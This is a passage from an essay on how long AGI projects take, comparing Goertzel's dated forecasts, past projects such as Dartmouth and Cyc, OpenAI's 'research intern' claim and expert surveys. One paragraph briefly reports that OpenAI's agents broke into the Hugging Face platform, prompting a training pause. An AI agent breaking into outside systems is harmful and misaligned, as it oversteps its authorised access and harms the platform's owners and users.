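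Nobody has a comparable set of finished AGI projects from which to calculate the spread of estimation errors. That spread is probably larger than in commercial software, because an AGI team must solve research problems as well as write programs. The lognormal model may also understate extreme errors, since Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fitted their cost data better.

### Why estimates run short

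A plan usually leaves out some of the work. Jørgensen reports that checklists and records of past projects improve estimates partly because they remind people of activities they would otherwise forget and encourage them to allow time for unplanned work. Omissions almost always make an estimate too short, since people rarely offset them by including tasks the project doesn't need.

Even if the plan is complete, adding up the median durations of its steps can underestimate the total. Suppose a project has ten steps, done one after another, whose durations are independent and lognormal, each with a median of one year and a log standard deviation of 1. A planner who adds the medians will estimate ten years. But each step has a mean of 1.65 years, so the mean total is 16.5 years, and the median total is about 15. The planner's estimate is a third below that median, even though the estimate for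 each step was correct.

A schedule is more likely to slip when steps have to wait for one another, as they do in a design as interdependent as CogPrime. If a test can't begin until ten parts are ready, and each part independently has an even chance of being ready on time, the test has less than one chance in a thousand of starting on time.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that connections between components also explain the most extreme overruns, because a fault in one component can force changes in many others. They simulated projects with 300 components. About half had no connections, while one affected 75 others and another affected 25. In each run, one randomly chosen component went over budget, and the overrun spread along the connections. The totals from 5,000 runs were compatible with a power law. However, they let the first component overrun by up to 280 times its normal cost, which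 built extreme overruns into the model from the start. The simulation therefore shows that connections can spread a large overrun through a project, but it doesn't explain what causes it.

Competition also favors low estimates. Jørgensen found that companies tended to underestimate effort when they bid against one another on price, but not when they developed software for their own use. Suppose ten companies bid for a job, and their estimates are right on average with a spread of 0.5. The lowest bid will typically be slightly less than half of the true figure, so a client who always chooses the lowest bidder will see jobs take about twice the estimated effort, even though no company is systematically optimistic. Economists call this the winner's curse. AGI researchers who compete for donors may be in a similar position if donors prefer the project that promises results soonest.

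This kind of selection doesn't require a competitor. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of a couple considering repainting their kitchen cabinets. If they realize how much sanding and painting is involved, they may decide that the old color is fine, so they are more likely to start the job if they underestimate it. Likewise, a computer scientist who thinks AGI will take 60 years may choose another subject, while one who expects it within ten starts a project. The people who try to build AGI could then be too optimistic as a group even if computer scientists as a whole were not.

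### Correcting an estimate with similar projects

The standard remedy is to take the outside view, which means asking how long similar projects took instead of working through one's own plan. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a formal version, reference-class forecasting, which Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo proposed in 2003. The forecaster works out the distribution of results for a class of similar projects and compares the new project with it. *Planning for the planning fallacy* also describes a simpler method, used by Bent Flyvbjerg and others, which compares the predicted and actual costs of many past projects.

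A presentation from Simula, the Norwegian laboratory where Jørgensen works, applies the same idea to software. A team estimates the most likely effort, finds a group of projects that were about as hard to estimate, and uses the errors in those projects' estimates to adjust its own. Suppose the team expects to need 1,000 hours. If half of the similar projects needed more than 1.3 times their estimates, and a fifth needed more than twice their estimates, the team should plan for 1,300 hours and might budget for 2,000.

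Past errors are also a better basis for an estimate's range than intuition. According to Simula, software professionals asked for a minimum and a maximum give much the same range whether they are told to be 75 percent or 98 percent sure. Jørgensen concludes that such ranges are systematically too narrow and recommends basing them on historical errors.

There is some evidence that looking at similar past work improves estimates. Jørgensen reports that estimates become more accurate when a company has similar projects to compare. Buehler and colleagues studied 123 students who had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Students who made an ordinary prediction expected to finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Those who first recalled how they had done on similar assignments predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group also had to work out when they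 would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60 percent of them finished by the day they had predicted, compared with 29 percent of the first group.

However, the average size of the error was roughly two days in all three groups. The third group made as many predictions that were too long as too short, so the errors canceled out. The exercise therefore removed the bias but did not make individual predictions more accurate. If the same is true of larger projects, a funder with many projects would gain more from the correction than a researcher with only one.

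The outside view also depends on having a suitable class of past projects. In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends it as a fairly reliable remedy, but only for people doing something "broadly similar" to earlier projects. AGI research has no agreed class, and the choice of class changes the forecast a great deal. Multiplying Goertzel's 2008 range of 3 to 10 years by 1.2, the median for larger software projects, moves his dates to between 2012 and 2020. Multiplying it by 2.0, the Landmark average, gives 2014 to 2028. Spitzer's ten-year plan for a near-prototype fusion reactor has an error factor that is already more than 7 and still growing, which would give 2029 to 2078 at the earliest.

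A reference class made up only of AGI projects would be closer in subject, but none of those projects has an agreed completion date, so the class could provide only minimum error factors. The software studies mostly cover projects that finished, so a team that uses their typical delay is assuming that its own project will finish too.

Even a good reference class can go out of date when developers change how they work. *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation* (Boehm and Valerdi, 2008) describes how estimation errors fall as developers gain experience with one way of working and rise again when a new one replaces it. Boehm and Valerdi's statistical model, fitted to 161 projects, came within 30 percent of the actual schedule for only 64 percent of those same projects. AI coding tools may be another change in how developers work. If they speed up the work, a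 team that relies on its old records could overestimate how long it will need. But the tools may save many hours of programming without bringing the finishing date much closer if the team still has to wait for tests, reviews and decisions.

Parts of an AGI project resemble earlier work. A team could estimate the ordinary programming from past records, and CogPrime's thesis-sized research problems from how long a university's doctoral students usually take, then allow for steps that must wait for others to finish. But it would have no record of how long it takes to make the finished parts work together as a mind.

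The lack of a good reference class is a reason to give a wider range, but not to go back to trusting the plan. In unfamiliar work, people still forget tasks and still start the projects they underestimate, and they have less experience to help them correct these errors. Jørgensen lists very large, complicated software projects among those that nobody yet knows how to estimate accurately, partly because there are few earlier ones to learn from.

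## What AGI projects planned and what happened

AGI projects have no final error factors yet, but several have made dated plans, including some for smaller milestones whose outcomes are known. Goertzel's record is especially useful because he has given dates for the same basic design for more than 20 years, usually with a condition attached.

### Goertzel's dates from 2004 to 2026

In December 2004, Goertzel's colleague David Hart announced a drive to raise $80,000 for the nonprofit side of Novamente. The team wanted to finish a milestone called M10 by the end of 2005. M10 was a version of Novamente that would control a body in a simulated world and interact with agents and objects there, both physically and through language. Goertzel forwarded the announcement to another mailing list and explained that the team hoped to make the system do something exciting enough to attract serious research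 funding. The 2005 date was therefore a target that depended on raising the $80,000.

Part of M10 existed by early 2007. In his published talk, Goertzel described a humanoid figure that could pick things up and walk, a little awkwardly, while its teacher typed to it in a chat window. The team was working on games of fetch and on whether the system remembered that a hidden object still existed. But he said the simulated world was "just getting started" and the team hadn't done much with language learning. About two years had passed on work planned to take one, so the estimate was too short by a factor of at least about 2 if M10 required real use of language, and at most about 2 if a chat window was enough.

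His other dates were for AGI itself. The table includes the 2008 estimate for comparison.

| Date given | Expectation | Condition | Delivered | Open error factor, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2007 | Powerful AGI by 2020, by some computer science method | A concerted funding effort | No agreed AGI by 2020 | 1.4 |
| Early 2007 | AGI from Novamente in five years | Enough money, and everything going right | Part of the design, released as OpenCog | 4.0 |
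| August 2008 | Human-level AGI from his design in 3 to 10 years | Adequate funding | Part of the design | 1.8 to 6.1 |
| Roadmap for 2011–2023 | "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019–2021 | The design being about right | A new version of the software, under construction | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| July 2020 | Human-level AGI from Hyperon in 5 to 7 years | Reasonable funding | First public release of the software, late 2025 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
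| Early 2024 | Human-level AGI in 3 to 8 years | None | Not yet due | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Spring 2026 | Human-level AGI in 12 to 18 months, or 36 to 48 | None | Not yet due | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The roadmap was OpenCog's most detailed schedule. It divided the years from 2011 to 2023 into stages, with human-level AGI near the end, and with the caveat that the dates depended on the design being about right. Unlike a condition about funding, this one cannot be checked until the system works. If OpenCog missed the dates because the design was wrong, the caveat would excuse the estimate but not the design, which Goertzel most wanted to defend.

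The 2020 estimate concerned Hyperon. According to Mind Matters, Goertzel thought his company could "fairly likely" reach human-level AGI in five to seven years if its TrueAGI project received reasonable funding. The five years ended in July 2025. About four months later, the ASI Alliance, which Goertzel heads, released Hyperon Alpha 1. The ASI Alliance's *What exactly is the Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1?* describes it as the framework's first public release, containing a fast version of the Atomspace and MeTTa, a programming language for reasoning and finding patterns. The software was still at an early stage. The ASI Alliance announced that it ran fast on some kinds of task and that later modules would extend this to others, and OpenCog still describes version 0.2.10 of its Hyperon package as "pre-alpha".

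In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a recruitment post online by May 2026, Goertzel wrote that the infrastructure existed "in early but scalable form" and that his colleagues were working to build a full human-level architecture on top of it. He listed working pieces, including PLN, the attention system and OmegaClaw, an agent that combines parts of Hyperon with a language model. So in the sixth year of a five-to-seven-year estimate, the team had tools and components but had not yet built the full architecture.

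### Whether the remaining time has shrunk

A reader can compare these estimates with each other even if the funding never came. If a team works through a known list of tasks, the funded time it still needs should fall as it completes them, even if progress is slow.

In early 2007, Goertzel thought his project might need five years of funded work. In July 2020, he thought it would need another five to seven years. The team had built and released a great deal of software in between, but the expected completion date had moved back by more than 13 years.

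The comparison is a little unfair to him. The 2007 figure was a best case that required everything to go right, while he considered the 2020 figure fairly likely. If a likely estimate in 2007 would have been ten or fifteen years, the remaining time did fall. That would still be slow progress for 13 years, and the 2007 figure would have given listeners a poor idea of how long the project would probably take. Starting the software over may also have made the team repeat some work.

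His forecasts have moved less since 2020. The midpoint of his 2020 range was mid-2026. In early 2024, he told a conference in Panama that people would most likely build human-level AGI in 2029 or 2030, with a chance of 2027 (Al-Sibai, *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*). In January 2026, he gave 2027–28 as his best guess and called AGI during 2026 "possible, not probable" (Goertzel, 2026, *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*). His predicted date has therefore moved back by roughly one to four years in six years, instead of one year every year.

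Goertzel's 2020 estimate was for his own project, whereas his later forecasts are for AGI built by anyone and reflect the rapid progress of large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. He doesn't distinguish the two very sharply, though. In the debate that Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* in June 2026, he said he thought he could reach AGI before the big companies.

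In that debate he agreed that 2029 was still a good estimate, and said it might be 2027 or 2032. He had given his shortest estimate, 12 to 18 months, a few weeks earlier in the recruitment post, which invited executives, researchers and investors to join a new organization. He added that AGI could "easily" take 36 to 48 months. The three forecasts from 2026 overlap, so they don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the post's headline would have seen only the shortest one.

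### "If we really, really try"

Liron Shapira, the podcaster who hosted the debate, suggested that Goertzel's 2007 prediction of AGI within ten years was about a decade early. Goertzel replied that he had called the talk "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", and that the species "certainly didn't" try. In his view, the people who controlled the resources began to try only when ChatGPT shocked them.

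OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the ten years began then, they will end in 2032, and the prediction isn't late. This is a reasonable reading of a conditional estimate of how fast the whole field could move. It doesn't support the estimates for his own design, because most of the new money went to language models, which he regards as a useful component of an AGI but not its center. If a language model became AGI in 2030, "ten years if we try" would look like a good forecast, but CogPrime would still be untested.

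In 2005 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known that people would try just hard enough. Goertzel answered that Kurzweil had extrapolated curves of computing power, which already reflected how readily people invest in a technology once they have seen it work. Kurzweil's method didn't require a design. By December 2026 his forecast had an open error factor of 0.9, better than that of any estimate Goertzel made for his own project before 2020.

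After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. If Huang and Brockman are right, Goertzel's 2007 forecast for the field has a final error factor of about 1.4, and his 2024 range of three to eight years was too long, since AGI arrived after two and a half. The estimates for Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon would remain unresolved.

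### Four projects whose goals moved

Other ambitious AI projects also took a multiple of the planned time, but how late they were often depends on which version of the goal one uses.

In July 1966, Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote a memo called *The Summer Vision Project*. It described the project as "an attempt to use our summer workers effectively" in building a significant part of a visual system. This was more modest than the popular story, in which Papert expected students to solve computer vision in one summer. In July the workers would write programs to separate simple objects, such as balls and bricks, from a plain background. In August they would move on to harder objects, such as cigarette packs, and eventually tools and cups. The final goal was a program that could name the objects in view.

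The students didn't produce such a system that summer. In 1970, an MIT robot looked at a structure made of blocks and built a copy, which is close to what Papert wanted for the simplest scenes. That took more than four years instead of two months, an error factor of about 27. Programs that could name a wide range of everyday objects in ordinary photographs with fair accuracy arrived around 2012, a factor of about 280. Papert's estimate was far too short by either measure, but the second task is much harder than the one in his memo.

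Japan's Fifth Generation project had more time and far more money. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts, quotes a textbook that describes the project as a ten-year plan, announced in 1981, to build intelligent computers. The planners talked about machines that would converse, translate and interpret pictures. The work began in 1982, and over the next decade the researchers concentrated on computers that could carry out many steps of logical inference at once. They built these computers roughly on schedule, but the intelligent behavior didn't follow. Computers began to converse fluently around 2022, using neural networks and quite different hardware. The error factor is therefore about 1 for the computers and about 4 for the conversation, if success by other people counts as finishing the project.

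The American response included a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, where the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984. Cyc was an attempt to write down enough common sense for a computer to understand ordinary situations and learn the rest by reading. In 1986, Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017, the system held about 25 million rules and other assertions, but it still couldn't learn as broadly as he had hoped. His team had spent more than 1,000 person-years on it, at least 2.9 times his estimate, and the job wasn't finished.

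The size of the job grew much more than the effort did. Cyc ended up with about 100 times as many entries as Lenat had thought it would need, although the two counts aren't strictly comparable because many of the later entries were simple facts. His team missed the estimate because it had misjudged how much there was to write, not because it wrote slowly. Lenat was wrong about both the work and the time it would take, whereas Goertzel's argument assumes that researchers can know what needs to be done even if they can't say how long it will take.

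In a 2009 talk, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. The European Union later made the Human Brain Project, which he helped to found, one of its flagship research programs. The project began in October 2013 and was planned to last ten years and cost about a billion euros. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its aims and management. After a review, Markram lost his leading role and the project shifted towards shared databases, brain atlases and computing tools. It ended in September 2023, having received about 600 million euros.

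Markram's laboratory published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's brain in 2015. A human brain has about 86 billion. Counted from the 2009 talk, the open error factor for a human brain is 1.7, and nobody is close to simulating one. A simulated brain would not automatically be an AGI, but Markram, like Goertzel, made his promise when he had a definite plan and needed a large budget to carry it out.

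| Project | Original plan | Result | Error factor for the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer Vision Project | A program that names objects, in about two months | Simple blocks in 1970, everyday objects around 2012 | 27 to 280 |
| Fifth Generation | Intelligent computers, ten years from 1981 | Inference machines on time, fluent conversation elsewhere around 2022 | About 4 |
| Cyc | 350 person-years of work | More than 1,000 by 2017, goal not reached | At least 2.9 (effort) |
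| Human Brain Project | A simulated human brain, ten years from Markram's 2009 talk | Databases, atlases and tools | 1.7 so far |

The Fifth Generation and the Human Brain Project both ran for about as long as their governments had planned, as fixed-term programs normally do. When funding ends after ten years, managers can't deliver the original goal in year 25, so they deliver something smaller in year ten. Comparing only the planned and actual closing dates therefore gives an error factor close to 1. By contrast, nothing forces AGI projects funded by small grants to close, so they can keep the same goal and postpone the date.

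### Ninety-five dated predictions

There is a larger sample of predictions by individuals. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the middle of any range and using his judgment for phrases such as "within thirty years".

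The most common forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from journalists, writers and other non-experts. The two groups' predictions had similar spreads, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years, excluding predictions beyond 2100. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not seem to improve a forecaster's ability to predict when AI would arrive.

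They also tested the suspicion that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and the data didn't support it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

A forecaster could honestly keep saying that AGI is 20 years away, though a cynic would say that 20 years is near enough to make the work seem important and far enough that nobody will check. Suppose AGI depends on an idea that has the same chance of occurring to someone every year. If that chance is about 3.4 percent, the median wait is 20 years, and after ten years without the idea it is still 20 years. The chance of waiting more than 70 years is about 9 percent, so a long run of failed forecasts would be unlucky but not absurd.

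Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguish "grind", which can be done with enough money and hard work, from "insight", which requires new ideas. They argue that people can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but not when insight will come. For example, they said in 2012 that nobody could predict when mathematicians would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had by then gone unproven for more than 150 years.

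Goertzel can't easily defend his own schedule by appealing to the need for insight, because he described his plan as well defined, with a few thesis-sized problems left to solve. Most of it would therefore take steady work rather than insight. He has typically said his project would take three to ten years with funding, whereas others have usually said about 20 years without mentioning funding. The method Armstrong used would turn Goertzel's 2008 estimate into a prediction of 2014, losing both the range and the funding condition.

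Kurzweil's forecast, on the other hand, fits the pattern well, because 2029 was 24 years away when he made it. If AGI arrives around then, people who said "about 20 years" in the 2000s will have been roughly right, including some who would have said the same in 1970. The pattern is a reason to distrust the method behind a forecast, but it doesn't prove that any particular forecast is wrong.

### The Dartmouth proposal

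The best-known early plan came from four of the most qualified people available. In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten researchers spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College studying artificial intelligence, a term the proposal introduced. They wanted to learn how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer.

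Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reviewed the proposal as if they didn't know what happened next. They found little sign of carelessness. The organizers had built computers and programming languages or founded fields of theory. They divided the problem into parts, knew that a machine couldn't search through every possibility, and discussed how to handle errors and unreliable components. Their confidence seems to have come from experience, since they had often solved hard problems by starting with a simple model and improving it, and the problems in AI looked similar.

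The organizers' estimate was a form of the outside view, and it failed because they chose the wrong comparison. Computers could already do calculations that only highly trained people could do, so it was natural to assume that something any child can do, such as understanding a sentence, would be easier. The organizers also assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a mind needs very little computing power. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes.

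Armstrong and colleagues called the proposal's predictions "very wrong" and wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet completed the tasks. The claim about the tasks is out of date, because AI systems now use language fluently and solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. "Very wrong" is also harsher than the proposal's wording justifies, because the organizers promised only a significant advance on at least one problem. Their error factor would be about 400 if they had meant to give machines the full use of language by the end of the summer. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to the workshop a program that could prove theorems in logic. They had written most of it beforehand, so the workshop deserves little credit for it, but it shows that the field was making progress.

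The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, was better at judging how long the rest would take. In 1965 he argued, correctly, that the field kept repeating a cycle of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty, and that the optimism of the time would fade as well. Armstrong and colleagues observe that, by any ordinary measure, the Dartmouth group should have been the more reliable source. The group's error suggests that a detailed plan and long experience may not keep an AI estimate from being several times too short.

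### How far famous failures can be trusted

A handful of famous failures is a biased sample. People remember the Summer Vision Project and the Dartmouth proposal because they fell so far short of their plans. A one-year AI project that took 14 months would get little attention.

Accounts of some of the best-known failures are also partly unreliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. Muehlhauser found that Minsky had denied saying it, that other researchers accused the reporter of inventing quotations, and that the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong. In 1960, Simon made the often-quoted claim that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs because they would still be relatively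 better at them. Muehlhauser also thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs, which would make the Fifth Generation a doubtful example of a failed attempt at AGI.

Other early forecasts are documented well enough to score. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, after 40 years, so the error factor was 4. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". In 1962 he predicted that machines would begin to improve themselves explosively in 1978, and by 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intelligence around 1994, give or take ten years. Like Goertzel, Good moved his date but remained confident, though his three milestones were slightly different.

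The larger database has its own bias. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from the same search and found that 46 came from just three groups: 5 from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people a single blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The searchers worked with the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky was one of the futurists, so they may have found the predictions of people they already knew. Goertzel was active on the same mailing lists, so his record and the database are not independent evidence about AI researchers in general.

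Bias can also make the record look too good, because projects that run out of money and disappear tend to be missing from it. Researchers who doubt that AGI is near rarely publish a date. According to Muehlhauser, most early AI papers gave no indication of when their authors expected human-level machines.

A survey avoids part of this problem because it also asks people who would not have volunteered a date. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would have the intelligence of an adult human. Muehlhauser reports that 27 percent answered 20 years or less, 32 percent answered 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent answered more than 50 years. By December 2026, about 54 years had passed, so an estimate of 20 years had an open error factor of 2.7 and an estimate of 50 years had one of 1.1. The most common answer, more than 50 years, could still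 be right.

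## Recent milestones that came on time or early

AGI projects have usually missed their early dates, but estimates of AI progress can also be much too long. Since 2020, AI has reached several milestones on time or early, including some in mathematics that came about 20 years sooner than researchers expected.

### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. These dates were somewhere between targets and estimates. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman thought them "plausible". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes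 his warning that "we may totally fail at this goal".

On 6 September 2026, 313 days after the livestream, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had the intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The error factor is 1.02 if the deadline was the first day of September and 0.93 if it was the last, so OpenAI was on time by its own account. The open error factor for March 2028 is still just under 0.5.

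Most of OpenAI's measurements concern how much its staff use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. By mid-August, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in the research organization. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the new figure as more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI measured how long agents ran, including any time they spent on hopeless ideas, rather than how much they produced.

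The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though researchers had more computing power too. OpenAI acknowledges that such figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and it expects research as a whole to speed up less than they suggest.

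OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether agents' past tasks had succeeded, left out the uncertain cases, and grouped the rest by how long they would have taken a person. Between January and July, agents generally became more successful at both easier and harder tasks. But someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

That figure leaves out the failures. If agents succeeded at 70 percent of these tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 35 percent without help. The tasks were also no longer than one working day, whereas OpenAI's definition mentions tasks of a few days. The company says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. All of this is consistent with the announcement, because the definition allows for human direction, but it means the "intern" usually needs some supervision to get through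 a day's work.

### Whether the definition came before the result

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. This would matter less if OpenAI had fixed the whole definition in advance, but it fixed only part of it.

In October 2025, Pachocki said the near-term goal was to prove that the intern could handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments, according to a paraphrase in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. By March 2026, his description was closer to the final definition. He told Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, that he was looking for a system that people could give tasks that would take a person a few days. He said in a podcast interview that spring (*OpenAI's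 Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, published by The Transcript Desk) that an intern would need more specific instructions than a fully automated researcher and would work alone for shorter periods. He gave the example of asking it to run an evaluation differently.

OpenAI published the "few days" standard about six months before it announced the result, but about five months after it named the date. The September definition doesn't mention proposing experiments, which would have been a harder test. The company may not have lowered its standard deliberately, since the October description is a journalist's paraphrase and Pachocki may have been speaking loosely.

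A larger problem is that OpenAI never said how often the intern had to succeed or how much help it could have. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that by March, AI could do experiments over a weekend that had once taken Pachocki a week of coding. By a generous standard, OpenAI already had its intern then, with an error factor below 0.5, but if the system had to complete most such tasks alone, OpenAI may not have had one even in September.

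OpenAI published the intervention rate, which a company interested only in looking good could have left out. But outside researchers would want stronger evidence that AI had automated AI research. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers said what would change their minds. Some wanted AI to complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, one suggested a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, and several would wait until human researchers were no longer necessary. OpenAI has not claimed the last two. Gear Live proposes watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. Anyone could check that, although extra computing power might also explain a faster pace.

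The goal for 2028 has the same weakness. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, a report on the livestream, describes a fully autonomous system that runs its own research projects. By September 2026 OpenAI was aiming for one that "can work under human supervision". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman had said he would rather define an automated researcher than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". The company still has time to publish a definition that outsiders can test.

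OpenAI may also miss its 2028 date for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of the research. In July 2026, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Pachocki has since written that he expects AI progress to depend increasingly on whether developers can monitor their systems, and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Such a delay wouldn't show that OpenAI had misjudged the work. But the company has not made the 2028 date conditional on safety, so it would be hard to tell afterwards whether caution had caused the delay.

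### Mathematics decades ahead of schedule

The largest errors in the other direction come from a survey of people who were not forecasting their own projects. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. The researchers estimated when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. About 250 people considered each task, and Grace and colleagues combined their answers to find the date by which the group gave the task a 50 percent chance of being feasible.

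Only six of the tasks had an expected wait of more than ten years, and the table shows five of them. The sixth, also with an expected wait of 12 years, was to work out the equations governing a virtual world after spending time in it.

| Task for AI | Expected wait from October 2023 | Closest result by December 2026 | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 27 years | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | 0.11 |
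| Prove a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal | 22 years | Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | 0.12 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a high-quality paper | 19 years | Unclear | Unknown |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 years | Not yet | At least 0.19 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 years | Unclear | Unknown |

In 1946, Paul Erdős proposed the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in May 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala used as an example of an unpredictable insight, is one of the Millennium Prize problems that the survey mentioned. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's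 model Claude, and a computer checked every step.

However, the survey required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", and Alpöge had guided Claude's approach. A result from a month earlier fits that condition better. Anthropic reported that one of its models, with no human input, had found the core of a method that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly a computer can solve certain logic problems. The conjecture is in theoretical computer science and only about 25 years old, so a strict judge might not accept this result either. If either result counts, the error factor is about 0.11.

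The strict wording matters more for the machine-learning tasks. OpenAI's figures show how often people step in during a single day's work, so they don't establish that its AI research intern can replicate a paper alone. If it could, the error factor would be about 0.25.

The expected waits also depend on how Grace and colleagues asked the question. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a certain probability of being reached, and the other half gave its probability by a certain year. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first method produced a wait of 17 years and the second 34, for a combined forecast of 24. If the 27-year wait for the unsolved problem shrank in the same proportion, from 24 to 17, it would be about 19 years, and the error factor would still be only 0.16.

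A more serious difficulty is that only about three years have passed since the survey. Among the tasks that researchers expected to take 12 years or more, any that AI has already done must have come early, and none can be late yet. Someone who scored only the finished tasks would conclude that researchers are always too pessimistic.

Even so, the results in mathematics came surprisingly early. If a task's duration follows a lognormal distribution with a spread of 1, it has about a 1.4 percent chance of taking less than a ninth of its median time. Among 39 tasks, one such surprise would not be very strange. But AI achieved both of the tasks with the longest expected waits after about three years. The two are so closely related that they should count as less than two independent surprises. The most likely explanation is that researchers misjudged how quickly AI would improve at mathematics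 in particular.

An earlier edition of the survey gives a fairer sample, because more of its dates have passed. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* compares the 2016 forecasts with what AI could do by early 2023. The experts had expected AI to reach nine of the milestones by then, and it had reached ten. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score would have risen to 0.26 if the experts had expected everything 1.5 times later, and to 0.29 if 1.5 times sooner.

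So the 2016 experts had no large bias in either direction. But they were only slightly better at predicting which milestones would arrive than a forecaster who answered "50 percent" to every question, which would score 0.25.

### Test scores that rose faster than forecast

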